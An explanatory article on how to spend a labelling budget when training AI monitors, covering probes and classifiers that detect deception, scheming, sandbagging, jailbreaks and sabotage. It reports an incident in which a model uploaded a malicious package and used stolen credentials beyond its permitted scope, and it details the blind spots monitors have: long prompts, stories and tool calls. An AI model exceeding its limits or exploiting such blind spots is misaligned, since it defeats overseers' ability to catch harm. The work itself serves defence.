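# Where to spend a limited labeling budget when training AI monitors meant to generalize

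## Monitors, labels and the budget decision

A monitor is a classifier that reads an AI system's inputs, outputs, actions or internal activations and scores how likely it is that something is wrong. Developers use monitors to catch people who seek harmful help, and models that deceive users or take unauthorised actions. A high score can block a reply, send a transcript to a human reviewer, or halt an agent (a model that works through a task by issuing commands and using tools).

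Most monitors learn from labelled examples. A label is a judgment about one example, such as harmful or harmless. The developer usually pays for labels before the system is in wide use, and so has to guess which cases the monitor will meet. Money spent labelling fraud in chat conversations can't also be spent on sabotage in coding sessions. The developer has to spend a limited budget so that the monitor also works on cases nobody labelled.

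### Three forms of monitor

The quickest monitor to set up is a prompted language model. The developer describes the bad behaviour, adds the transcript and asks a general-purpose model for a verdict. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, had the model answer 1 or 0 and used the probability of "1" divided by the combined probability of "1" and "0" as the score. A prompted monitor needs no training labels, though the developer still needs some labelled cases to tell a good prompt from a bad one. It is expensive to run because a second model has to process everything the first one handles.

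A fine-tuned classifier starts from the same kind of language model and trains it further on labelled examples. For each example, training compares the model's answer with the label and adjusts the model's weights to make the correct answer more likely. Martin and Roger used 50,000 synthetic conversations about cyber harm, another 50,000 about chemical harm and 4,000 agent transcripts. Sets of 50,000 conversations are affordable when a model writes them, but much less so when experts have to judge each one.

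The third form is the probe, a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activations rather than on its text. Activations are the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes each token (a word or piece of a word). The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results, averages over the tokens and converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. Training picks weights that keep the total penalty over the labelled examples small. The penalty is −ln(score) for a bad example and −ln(1 − score) for a harmless one. A bad example therefore adds 0.11 to the total if its score is 0.9 and 2.30 if its score is 0.1, so confident mistakes affect the weights most, and a wrong label affects them just as much but in the wrong direction.

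Probes are cheap to run because they reuse activations the monitored model already computes. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and these matched the performance of prompted language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google DeepMind has since deployed such probes. For agents, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on 163,016 labeled transcripts and found them slightly better than text monitors that could see an agent's actions but not its reasoning. Kramár and colleagues also combined the two kinds of monitor, letting the probe decide the clear cases and passing the uncertain ones, about 8%, to a language model. This gave a lower error than either alone, though with wide error bars.

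### Measuring a monitor when misbehaviour is rare

A monitor scores each case, and the developer picks the threshold above which a score raises an alarm. AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, is the chance that the monitor scores a random bad case above a random good one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is the share of bad cases caught when the threshold is set so that only a chosen share of good cases raise an alarm.

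An invented test set has three bad transcripts, scored 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and five harmless ones, scored 0.8, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The bad transcript has the higher score in thirteen of the fifteen possible pairs of one bad and one harmless transcript, so the AUROC is 13/15, or 0.87. A developer who tolerates one false alarm in five harmless transcripts can set the threshold at 0.35 and catch all three bad ones. A developer who tolerates no false alarms has to set it above 0.8 and catches only one. The AUROC is the same for both developers because it doesn't depend on the threshold.

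The second developer's position is more common in use, because harmless transcripts vastly outnumber bad ones. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100 transcripts in a million are bad and that the monitor catches 90 of them at a false-positive rate of 1%. It also flags 9,999 harmless transcripts, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the false alarms drop to about 1,000. If the monitor still catches 60 bad transcripts, about one alarm in eighteen is real, which a review team might be able to tolerate.

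Serious real misbehaviour may be even rarer. According to IT Brief UK, a trade publication, OpenAI ran a monitor over tens of millions of its internal coding sessions in five months. About 1,000 sessions raised a moderate alert, many of them deliberate tests, and no real session reached the highest alert level. In a 2026 assessment of security incidents involving its Claude models, Anthropic described searching roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan passed 9.2 million of them to a second scan, and the search found four serious incidents, all of which the company already knew about.

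A monitor can have an excellent AUROC and still be useless at the threshold a developer can accept, so AUROC alone is weak evidence that a labelling plan worked. Researchers have adapted their measures to account for this. For strong classifiers, Martin and Roger use a version of AUROC that counts only false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. Kramár and colleagues give false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks.

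### The decision, stated formally

Let *d* stand for a domain (a subject area or setting from which examples come, such as medical chats or coding-agent transcripts), *h* for a level of difficulty, and *s* for a source of labels, such as an expert, a crowd worker or another model. The developer chooses *n*(*d*,*h*,*s*), the number of labels to buy for each combination. Each such label costs *c*(*d*,*h*,*s*), and opening a domain at all costs a fixed sum *F*(*d*). The purchases have to satisfy

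Σ *c*(*d*,*h*,*s*) × *n*(*d*,*h*,*s*) + Σ *F*(*d*) ≤ *B*

where the second sum covers only the domains the developer opens, and *B* is the budget left after setting aside labels for testing.

Training on the whole purchase *n* produces a monitor with some expected loss *L*(*d*; *n*) in each domain *d*, for instance a weighted sum of misses and false alarms. Labels from one domain can also reduce the loss in another, an effect called transfer. The developer wants a low loss on the deployment distribution, the mix of cases the monitor will be used on, but knows neither that mix nor *L* when buying the labels.

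To keep loss low across domains, the developer can guess a weight *q*(*d*) for each domain and minimise the weighted average, Σ *q*(*d*) × *L*(*d*; *n*). Another option is to minimise the loss in the worst domain, max *L*(*d*; *n*), which doesn't require guessing how common each domain is.

Weighted error under a guessed mix and worst-case error can rank the same monitors in opposite orders, as they do in the results of Kramár and colleagues. Their weighted error is in effect a guessed mix, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. By this measure, a standard attention probe, which learns which tokens to weigh most heavily, does better than a variant that scores a prompt by its most suspicious tokens (3.53% against 4.50%). But the attention probe misses 87.88% of attacks hidden in very long prompts,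 while the variant's highest error on any of the nine test sets is 24.59%. The variant also raises false alarms on 6.53% of long but ordinary prompts, where the attention probe raised none, so a developer with mostly innocent traffic might reasonably prefer the attention probe. Even comparing monitors by their worst-case error requires a judgment about how bad each kind of error is.

Neither reading protects against a case that is missing from the list of domains, and such a case has already occurred. All four incidents that Anthropic assessed took place in cybersecurity exercises. The instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials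 from one of them to get into a security vendor's database.

Anthropic wrote that its pre-release testing "did not anticipate" the incidents. They occurred in cybersecurity exercises that the company ran regularly before releases, so a count of domains would have shown no gap. But its tests lacked one kind of case, where a kind is a group of examples within a concept that share a situation and a way of going wrong. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its permitted scope.

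Part of the failure came from incomplete coverage rather than labels. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards, and a classifier cannot flag a transcript it never receives. Full coverage would still not have been enough for every monitor. When Anthropic later tested its monitors on the incidents, the new live ones caught the behaviour reliably, but a new set of offline monitors, which review the model's written reasoning after the fact, would have missed the PyPI case. The reasoning repeatedly described the environment as simulated, and the monitors relied on that description in their verdict.

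### What makes a label expensive

Some labels cost very little. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, crowd workers labelled comments for about 8 cents each, and a language model labelled nearly 26,000 of them for $28. Specialists can also label short prompts quickly. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) allowed volunteers with safety or content-moderation experience about 30 minutes for 40 prompts, or about 45 seconds each.

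Agent transcripts take far longer to label. In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), four annotators with software expertise marked every error in 148 transcripts. A first pass took 30 to 40 minutes per transcript, and four 20-minute rounds of verification brought the total to 110 to 120 minutes. The annotators did not check anything outside the transcript, such as whether a web page really contained what the agent reported, so a label that depends on such facts would take longer. A good-or-bad verdict might take less time than a full list of errors, but the annotator still has to find the bad step. It is not yet safe to leave that search to a model. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), current research agents could not locate cheating well enough on a test called HackBench. *Failure as a Process* (2026) called purely manual labelling of its 1,794 coding-agent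 transcripts "prohibitively expensive" and instead had a model draft the labels, after which two people reviewed each failed transcript in full.

Labels that require expertise take longer to produce and cost more per hour. *SciHazard* (2026) had doctoral candidates judge 173 answers to dangerous scientific questions, with three judging each answer. They checked the claims against the literature, wrote out what an attacker could do with them and scored the risk. This took an average of 1.47 hours per answer, and each of two quality reviews added 0.62 hours, for a total of 2.71 hours. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of medical errors in chatbot answers, found that medical experts needed information beyond what they already knew in 12% of their decisions, and fact-checkers in 35%. Fortune (2026) reported that Mercor, a company that recruits specialists to train AI systems, advertised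 work at $10 to $150 an hour and stated an average of $86.

Multiplying the three sets of hours by that average gives only rough prices, since short prompts seldom need people paid $86 an hour and some specialists cost more.

| Example to label | Labour per example | Cost at $86 an hour | Examples for $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt (*How I Aligned Your Model*) | 45 seconds | about $1 | about 93,000 |
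| Agent transcript, with verification (Deshpande and colleagues) | 110 to 120 minutes | $158 to $172 | about 580 to 630 |
| Answer to a dangerous scientific question (*SciHazard*) | 2.71 hours | $233 | about 430 |

The prices apply only when the developer already has examples worth labelling, which is often not the case for serious misbehaviour. If one transcript in 10,000 were bad (an invented rate), a developer who labelled random transcripts at $172 each would pay about $1.7 million for every bad one found. Developers therefore filter transcripts before anyone labels them, or manufacture the bad cases. Hollinsworth and colleagues manufactured theirs because models rarely deceive of their own accord. They ran deception games, instructed or pressured models to lie, and built 76% of their data by adding follow-up questions to existing datasets, with honest answers in some rows and false answers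 in others. This gave them plenty of bad examples, but they describe the resulting training set as largely artificial.

The last component is the fixed cost *F*(*d*) of opening a domain. Before the first usable label arrives, someone has to write guidelines, train annotators and, for agents, often build an environment in which the behaviour can occur. Good public figures for monitors are scarce, so the nearest evidence comes from other work. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), which covers a video captioning project, reports that the largest single cost was training annotators upfront. SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, reported that a simulated website for training agents often costs about $20,000. At that price, and at $172 a label, opening one more domain costs the same as labelling about 116 transcripts in a domain already open. However, developers can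 reuse an environment, which spreads the cost over later monitors.

These choices have a natural order because each one limits the next. The developer first decides which differences between training and use to prepare for, since these determine what counts as a separate domain or kind. The developer then chooses how many domains to label and how deeply to label each, followed by how difficult the cases should be. After that, the developer can decide when to pay experts, where related or synthetic data can replace scarce cases, and whether to let the current model pick the next cases to label. The developer can divide the money only after making these choices. The size of the test set is decided last, although the developer has to reserve those labels before training begins.

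## Which differences from the training data break a monitor

A developer who trains a monitor on short English chats about fraud may later need it to assess Swahili text, forty-turn conversations, or an agent that deletes log files. Each of these is a distribution shift, meaning a difference between the cases a monitor was trained on and those it is later used on. Some shifts hardly affect a monitor and others make it nearly useless, so labels that cover a harmless shift are wasted. The shifts that might matter are changes in topic, type of misbehaviour, conversation length, number of turns, tool use, language, and whether the monitored model wrote the text itself.

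### Large differences can be harmless

How different new cases look is a poor guide to which differences will break a monitor. The early evidence comes from *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, in which Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built a testbed of 69 shifts in eight categories. For each shift, they trained reward models on one dataset and tested them on another. Reward models are closely related to monitors, and these were classifiers that pick which of two responses follows an instruction better.

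Six of the categories were simply meant to be extreme shifts, such as from cooking to mathematics or from easy questions to hard ones. The models generalized well across most of these. LLaMA-30B, trained to judge answers to Python programming problems, was right on 84% of US history questions, where guessing would give 50%.

The other two categories tested for particular misunderstandings, and the models did much worse on them. After training on ordinary instructions and exam questions, LLaMA-30B preferred plainly disobedient responses when the prompt offered $100 for disobeying. In the training data, the response that followed the instruction was usually also the one a sensible person would write, so the labels were consistent with choosing responses for either reason. Larger models did better on the extreme shifts but, on average, no better on these two categories.

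Clymer and colleagues then collected 15 of the hardest shifts into a benchmark. The best of the seven training methods they tried scored near or below chance on six of the 15 shifts. One of the 15 is a switch to answers in Spanish, so an extreme-looking shift isn't always safe either. The models are old and small by current standards, and the result needs checking on monitors.

### Topic and type of misbehaviour

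Topic seems to matter little for deception probes. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on short factual statements, such as one about the size of the blue whale. Each statement appeared once after an instruction to be honest and once after one to be deceptive, and the probe had to tell which instruction came before it. The probe never saw the last five tokens of a statement, so that it couldn't rely on whether the statement turned out to be true.

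The researchers varied four things: the pair of instructions, the set of facts, the layer of the model, and the tokens the probe read. They trained 2,000 probes on different combinations, scored each on held-out deception examples, and calculated how much of the variance in scores each choice explained. The instruction pair explained 70.6%, the layer 2.7%, the topic and structure of the facts 2.5%, and the choice of tokens 0.6%. On a second, larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0% and the facts 4.5%.

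These shares depend on how widely each factor varied. The twelve sets of facts differed in subject and sentence structure, with if-else constructions as well as simple statements, but all of them were factual statements. The instructions ranged from white lies to forgery. Moving from whale sizes to medical records might matter more than moving from whale sizes to history. Still, results from an older detector support the same conclusion. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) trained a classifier on lies that GPT-3.5 told on request, and the classifier separated lies from truthful answers almost perfectly on new topics.

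The instruction pair matters so much because it defines what the probe detects. On a dataset of models lying under pressure, a probe trained with the default instructions had an AUROC of 0.374, which is worse than guessing. A probe trained with instructions about lying under pressure reached 0.697. Across ten datasets, the default averaged 0.689 and the best-matched probes averaged 0.797. The 0.797 is an upper bound, because Natarajan and colleagues picked the best probe for each dataset after seeing the scores on it. They also tested probes matched in advance to 16 types of deception, using synthetic examples. The matched probe beat the default for 12 types but ranked among the top three for only 8. Knowing the type of deception therefore helps in choosing training data, but matching the data to that type doesn't reliably produce the best probe.

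Other work on lie detection also finds that the type of lie matters. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that detectors often fail to transfer from one type to another, particularly when nothing in the transcript reveals the lie. According to *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), every detector except a probe trained on Liars' Bench itself failed on one set of lies in that benchmark, about hazardous knowledge.

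The fullest test of new types of misbehaviour covers more than deception. Commercial safety classifiers have trained on so many known failures that it is hard to find one that is new to them. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) therefore trained their own on 85,164 conversations. These included ordinary chat prompts and responses at varying levels of harm, but left out seven types of failure, which became the test sets of a benchmark called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution). The researchers set the alarm threshold so that 1% of familiar harmless conversations exceeded it, then measured recall on each type. The second column of results adds two detectors of unfamiliar inputs.

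| Test set | Recall, classifier alone | Recall, with both detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe conversations like those in training | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Controlling: advice that subtly harms the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks: prompts that disguise a harmful request | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming: reasoning that reveals a hidden malicious plan | 37.1% | 51.4% |
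| Hidden tool calls, such as emailing out a user's data | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Lies about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |

The classifier, a fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B, did best on controlling advice, the type closest to its training data. When a language model searched the training set for each type, it matched 7.8% of conversations to the description of controlling advice and under 3% to any other type, though Feng and colleagues attribute most of these matches to the language model's mistakes. Length doesn't explain the failures, because the test conversations overlapped with the training data in length and reading level.

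Tool use may explain some of them. In the training data, calls to outside tools always succeeded and carried the label "safe", and the classifier seems to have learned to associate tool calls with that label. In one test case, a music app returned an error, but the assistant told the user that the new playlist was ready. However, the tool and code sets changed the kind of prompt as well as the kind of misbehaviour, so the benchmark can't show how much each contributed.

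The first detector measures how far a conversation's activations lie from those of safe training conversations. If *x* is the vector of activations at the last token, and *μ* and *Σ* are the mean and covariance of such vectors over the safe training data, the Mahalanobis distance is

√((*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*))

Dividing by the covariance makes a step in a direction where safe conversations vary little count for more than an equal step in a direction where they vary a lot. The second detector uses the perplexity of a language model trained to predict safe conversations. Perplexity is higher when the model assigns lower probability to the tokens. The combined score is the classifier's score plus *λ* times the detectors' score. The researchers used the largest *λ* that didn't reduce recall on familiar unsafe cases, so they needed no examples of the new failures to set it.

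Adding the detectors raised average recall from 39% to about 45% when the familiar unsafe conversations are included, and from 31% to 39% over the seven new types alone. Most of the gain on the new types came from jailbreaks, scheming and flattery. A flattering reply is full of unusual words, but a lie about one tool call makes only a few tokens surprising, too few to show up in the conversation's average. The detectors take little compute to add, and a small classifier with both did as well as one twenty times its size without them, but they don't replace labels for tool misuse or insecure code.

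Unfamiliar conversations are also often harmless. With the Mahalanobis detector added, the monitor flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's training data cut this to 7.6% and left average recall unchanged. Harmless examples from a new setting can therefore be a very good use of the labeling budget, even when the developer has no harmful ones.

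Feng and colleagues also tested whether more varied training would solve the problem. They added six of the seven new types to the training set and tested on the one left out. Recall rose to 81.6% on scheming and 40.7% on hidden tool calls, but reached only 1.9% on insecure code. Variety helps with some unseen failures, but a developer can't count on it to help with a particular one.

### Why a probe can miss what the model represents

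A monitor may fail on a new type of case because the model's activations lack the information it needs, or because the activations contain that information but the training labels didn't single it out. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found the second problem in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained a probe on deception in role-play and tested it on three other datasets. In two of them, a model conceals insider trading, either in a report or when asked to confirm it. In the third, a model sandbags, which means it deliberately does badly on a test.

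The role-play probe had an AUROC of 0.706 on the insider-trading reports, 0.874 on the confirmations and 0.606 on sandbagging. The researchers then trained new probes on examples from each of these datasets, using only the first 100 principal components of the role-play activations, the directions along which those activations varied most. These probes reached 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869, respectively. The 100 directions therefore contained useful information that the role-play probe, which weighted them differently, did not fully use.

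In a simplified example, a probe scores each response as *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, where *x*₁ is 1 if the response is deceptive, *x*₂ is 1 if it is theatrical, and each is 0 otherwise. Suppose that in the training data every deceptive response is theatrical and every honest one is plain. The training scores then depend only on the sum *w*₁ + *w*₂, so the labels don't determine how to divide it between the two weights. Training usually penalises large weights, for instance by adding a multiple of *w*₁² + *w*₂² to the loss, and for a given sum this penalty is smallest when the weights are equal. On new data, a deceptive but plain response then gets the same score as an honest but theatrical one.

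Adding another thousand theatrical lies and plain truths would not change how the monitor splits its weight between theatricality and deception, but adding a handful of honest, theatrical responses would shift weight onto deception. The number of labels can therefore matter less than the contrasts among the labeled examples. It is a separate question which misleading features a model picks up most readily and how the difficulty of the cases affects this.

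In the real activations, Yoo and Skapars searched for a small set of components on which a probe trained only on role-play would also work on new datasets. Sets of 8 to 15 components raised the AUROC by 0.22 on the insider-trading reports and 0.23 on sandbagging. The search used labels from the new datasets, so it shows that good sets exist but not how to find them in advance.

They also tried choosing components without such labels. A language model read the examples that scored highest and lowest on each component, described the contrast, and rated how well it would carry over to other settings. A probe on the 19 top-rated components reached 0.881 on the insider-trading reports, but only 0.662 on sandbagging. These results come from one model and one training dataset, and the researchers didn't intervene on the components to confirm what they represent. For a labelling budget, the useful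 part of the study is its comparison of a probe trained on the old data with one trained on the new data, because the gap between their scores shows how much new labels could help.

### Length, turns and tools

Several of Google DeepMind's cyberattack probes failed on long prompts. Kramár and colleagues trained the probes mainly on short prompts, both attacks and harmless requests, with some multi-turn conversations. They used four other kinds of prompts only for testing: long harmless prompts, long prompts containing an attack, known jailbreaks, and attacks rewritten as stories by a model. The long prompts were mostly computer code and averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

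| Share of attacks missed | Short | Long | Several turns | Known jailbreaks | Rewritten as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe, short training | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, long prompts added | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% |
| Rolling attention probe, short training | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

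A simple averaging probe did even worse than the attention probe on long prompts, missing 99.1% of the attacks. In a made-up example, if 100 tokens of an attack each score 5 and the other 50 tokens in the prompt each score −1, the average is 3, which would clearly trigger an alarm. If the same 100 tokens are among 899,900 harmless ones that each score −1, the average is −0.999. An attention probe's learned weights help, but enough harmless tokens can still outweigh the attack.

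Adding long prompts to the training data fixed this but made training cost 22 times as much. The extra money went to computing rather than labelling, because the activations for the long prompts don't all fit in the accelerators' memory. The rolling attention probe got most of the benefit without any long training examples. It takes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and uses the highest, so harmless text elsewhere in the prompt can't lower the score. A developer who paid to label long transcripts after seeing the first result would have spent money on a problem that a different probe could mostly solve.

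Neither remedy helped as much with the other shifts. The probes still missed more than a quarter of the multi-turn attacks, but only 41 of the 3,175 training examples were attacks of this kind, so this is weak evidence about what adding more would do. All three probes missed at least 35% of attacks rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation requires both a suitable probe and varied training data, but their error bars are wide, and the smaller differences in the table may be noise.

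Monitors that read text can also have trouble with long inputs. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a cheaper model with the same instructions as Flash, missed 55% of the long attacks. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) stretched agent transcripts from 2 turns to 64 by adding unrelated work. Two of the seven monitors that were nearly perfect on short sessions did barely better than chance on long ones, and their short-session scores did not predict which two. The average over all seven declined smoothly, but that did not describe any individual monitor well.

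A small amount of extra text may be enough to break a monitor. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested five safety classifiers on conversations with retrieved documents added, as when a chatbot looks things up before answering. Adding a single harmless, irrelevant document flipped a noticeable share of the verdicts.

However, the probes of Hollinsworth and colleagues worked very well on long agent transcripts full of tool calls, even though their training data consisted mostly of simple conversations. They had an AUROC of 98.7% in the SHADE-Arena test environments and 98.0% in the BashArena ones. How the researchers used the probes may partly explain this. After every tool call, they inserted a question, such as whether the model had done anything the user did not ask for. They then supplied the answers "yes" and "no" in turn and took the difference between the probe's two scores.

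The inserted question made an unfamiliar transcript end like most of the training examples. But on BashArena's long episodes, general questions raised false alarms, so the researchers switched to a question specifically about a hidden side task. The agents in these tests had instructions to carry out such a task, which may be easier to detect than misbehaviour an agent comes up with itself.

### Authorship and language

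The same experiment is the best evidence on whether the monitored model has to write the training examples. Of the models that Hollinsworth and colleagues probed, one had written 3% of the examples, another 0.7%, and the rest none. The other examples came from other models or datasets. The probes did not fail on transcripts the models wrote themselves, which suggests that authorship does not matter a great deal.

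This matters for the budget because developers replace their models often. A probe has to be retrained for each new model, since activations differ between models, but the labelled text can be reused if the label doesn't depend on which model wrote it. Hollinsworth and colleagues made most of their labels reusable by concentrating on statements that contradict something earlier in the same transcript. A denial of having a hidden goal can be a lie from one model and true from another, so labels for such statements have to be checked again for each model. The probes detected many such lies after training mainly on contradictions, so the checking may only be needed for a test set.

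Evidence on language is thinner. The MOOD classifier, without its detectors, raised no false alarms on Swahili, but the Swahili set contained only safe conversations, so a classifier that never flagged Swahili text would have scored just as well. Natarajan and colleagues worked only in English. To save on labeling, *CREST* (2025) grouped 100 languages into clusters and trained a safety classifier on 13 widely used ones, with one or two from each cluster. It machine-translated the training text, so the labels carried over from the original language. A developer can also test a monitor this way, by translating both bad and harmless cases and measuring recall in each language.

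### A pilot that ranks the shifts

How much a shift in the data hurts performance also depends on the monitor, so a developer should run a small pilot before buying most of the labels. The pilot needs test cases from outside the training source. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026), a competition entry on safety classification, reports that a fine-tuned classifier scored 0.834 on validation data from the same source as its training data and 0.448 on the shifted test set.

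The pilot starts with a few hundred labelled cases from one setting that is cheap to label. The developer trains the monitor on some of them and sets the alarm threshold using separate harmless cases. The developer then uses the remaining cases to build test sets that each change one thing. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026) uses this design for a different kind of classifier, changing the prompt, the writing model or the dataset while holding the other two fixed.

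Many of these test sets need few new labels, because the developer can edit existing cases by padding a conversation with harmless text, spreading a request over several turns, translating it, or adding irrelevant tool calls. By comparison, 100 new bad cases for each of the seven candidate shifts would cost about $120,000 at the earlier price of $172 per agent transcript. Someone should check a sample of the edited cases, because an edit can make a harmful case harmless. When Kramár and colleagues had a model rewrite attacks as stories, they used an automated check that the response was still harmful. Editing can't produce new topics or new types of misbehaviour, so those need new cases.

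With 100 bad cases in a test set, a measured recall of 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. That is precise enough to detect large drops like those on long prompts or insecure code, but not to distinguish 85% from 90%. The developer should also count false alarms, at the same threshold, on harmless cases that differ from the training data, because recall alone would not show the Swahili result.

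For each shift that causes a clear drop, the developer adds a small batch of shifted cases to the training set and tests the monitor again on other shifted cases. Clymer and colleagues used a similar comparison and needed at most 650 examples to estimate what a model could achieve on a new dataset. If recall recovers, labeling more of these cases is a good remedy. If recall barely moves, the batch may be too small, the labels may be inconsistent, or the monitor may lack the information it needs. The developer should find out which before buying thousands more labels.

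The table gives invented results for a monitor that catches 85% of bad cases in its original setting. The last column is the gain in recall multiplied by the share of bad cases that the developer expects to differ in this way.

| Shift | Recall before | Recall after adding 100 cases | Expected share of bad cases | Extra catches per 100 bad cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New type of misbehaviour | 5% | 60% | 15% | 8.3 |
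| Long transcripts | 30% | 78% | 10% | 4.8 |
| New language | 70% | 80% | 20% | 2.0 |
| Tool use | 40% | 44% | 25% | 1.0 |
| New topic | 80% | 83% | 30% | 0.9 |

Labeling the new type of misbehaviour offers the largest gain, but at $172 a case the batch costs $17,200, or about $2,100 for each additional case caught per 100. If translating and checking a case costs $5, the language batch costs $500, or $250 for each additional catch, so the developer should buy it first. For long transcripts, the developer should try a different probe before paying for any labels. Tool use causes a large loss that labels barely reduce, so the developer might try inserting a follow-up question, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did. The developer can leave new topics until later, even though they are the most common difference.

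Using a smaller model can make the first round cheaper. Across the 69 shifts in Clymer and colleagues, the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.90 with that of a 7-billion-parameter model and at 0.95 with that of a 13-billion-parameter model. Length had an uneven effect in *The Oversight Gap*, which is a reason to repeat the worst few shifts on the monitor that will be used.

In those repeats, the developer should train on the kind of data they plan to label and test on the kind the monitor will be used on, because the direction can affect the result. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), probes trained on the safety dataset BeaverTails and tested on another, Toxic-chat, had an AUROC of 72.7%, and the reverse gave 83.9%. Changing the monitored model as well lowered performance further, so the developer should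 also test the two most damaging shifts together if they are likely to occur together in use.

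## More domains or more labels in each

Once the pilot has shown which shifts need labels, the developer has to choose between covering more domains or kinds and buying more labels in each. The common advice is to prefer breadth. Kramár and colleagues came to that view through their work on Gemini probes, and the evidence for it goes back at least to 2024.

*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained probes to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. A linear probe trained only on TruthfulQA was right on 82% of new TruthfulQA cases but only 54% of cases from eight other datasets, where guessing would give 50%. A probe trained on 41 datasets covering 14 tasks reached 69% on the same eight, none of which came from a task in the training data. Cutting each training dataset from as many as 800 examples to 10 hardly changed the accuracy, so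 about 410 varied examples worked roughly as well as tens of thousands.

This is good evidence that depth added little, but weaker evidence that breadth helped. Each new task also added examples, so Liu and colleagues never held the total number of examples fixed while changing the number of tasks. Breadth also didn't make up for a lack of examples from the test datasets. Adding other datasets from the same tasks as the test sets raised accuracy only from 69% to 71%, while adding examples from the test datasets themselves raised it to 79%.

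Two experiments published in October 2026 test the advice more directly. One measures how much labels for one kind of case help with another kind, and the other varies the number of sources in a training set of fixed size.

### How many examples one kind needs

In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes for three concepts: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether an assistant's reply could harm a person, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Four language models wrote the training conversations. Each training set had between 10 and 590 conversations, half of them positive examples, and the probes read activations from Gemma 3 27B and three smaller models. Checkervarty tested the probes on 14 evaluation sets totaling 6,462 conversations, with four sets for high-stakes situations, four for harmful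 replies, and six for instruction following. Each evaluation set represents one kind of conversation.

The concepts needed very different amounts of data. On Gemma, cutting the training set from 590 conversations to 80 lowered the AUROC of the high-stakes and harmful-reply probes by at most 0.06. The AUROC of the instruction probes fell by 0.08 to 0.21, depending on which model had written the data.

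To compare learning speeds, Checkervarty fitted a curve to each series of results:

*A*(*n*) = *L* + (*U* − *L*) / (1 + (*n*/*m*)^(−*k*))

Here *A*(*n*) is the AUROC after training on *n* examples, *L* is the floor where the curve starts, *U* is the level it approaches, *k* sets how steeply it climbs, and *m* is the half-gain size. When *n* equals *m*, the term (*n*/*m*)^(−*k*) is 1 for any *k*, so the probe has made half of the gain from *L* to *U*. If *k* is 1, the share of the gain simplifies to *n*/(*n* + *m*), so the probe has made 80% of the gain after 4*m* examples and 90% after 9*m*.

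The median half-gain size was 22 examples for high-stakes situations, 22 for harmful replies and 164 for instruction following. Across 383 curves, the concept and evaluation set together explained 42% to 45% of the variance in the logarithm of *m*. The model that wrote the data, the model the probe read and the detail of the prompt together explained less than 10%. For a third of the curves, the 95% interval for *m* spans more than a factor of ten, so the medians are more reliable than the estimate from any one curve.

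These counts also exclude the real labelled conversations that Checkervarty tested each probe on to decide when to stop training. There were between 290 and 1,908 of these per concept, from the same sources as the evaluation sets. A developer without such a set might need more training examples or get a worse probe.

### When one kind covers another

The instruction probes might have needed more data only because instruction following had six kinds and the other concepts had four. Checkervarty checked this by training three series of probes for each kind: one on that kind alone, one on the whole mixture, and one on the mixture without that kind.

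A probe trained on only one kind of example learned that kind quickly under every concept. The median half-gain size was 7 to 11 generated examples, or 9 to 17 real ones. No concept was much harder than the others when each kind was learned separately. The concepts differed greatly in how much the other kinds helped, which Checkervarty measured with three statistics.

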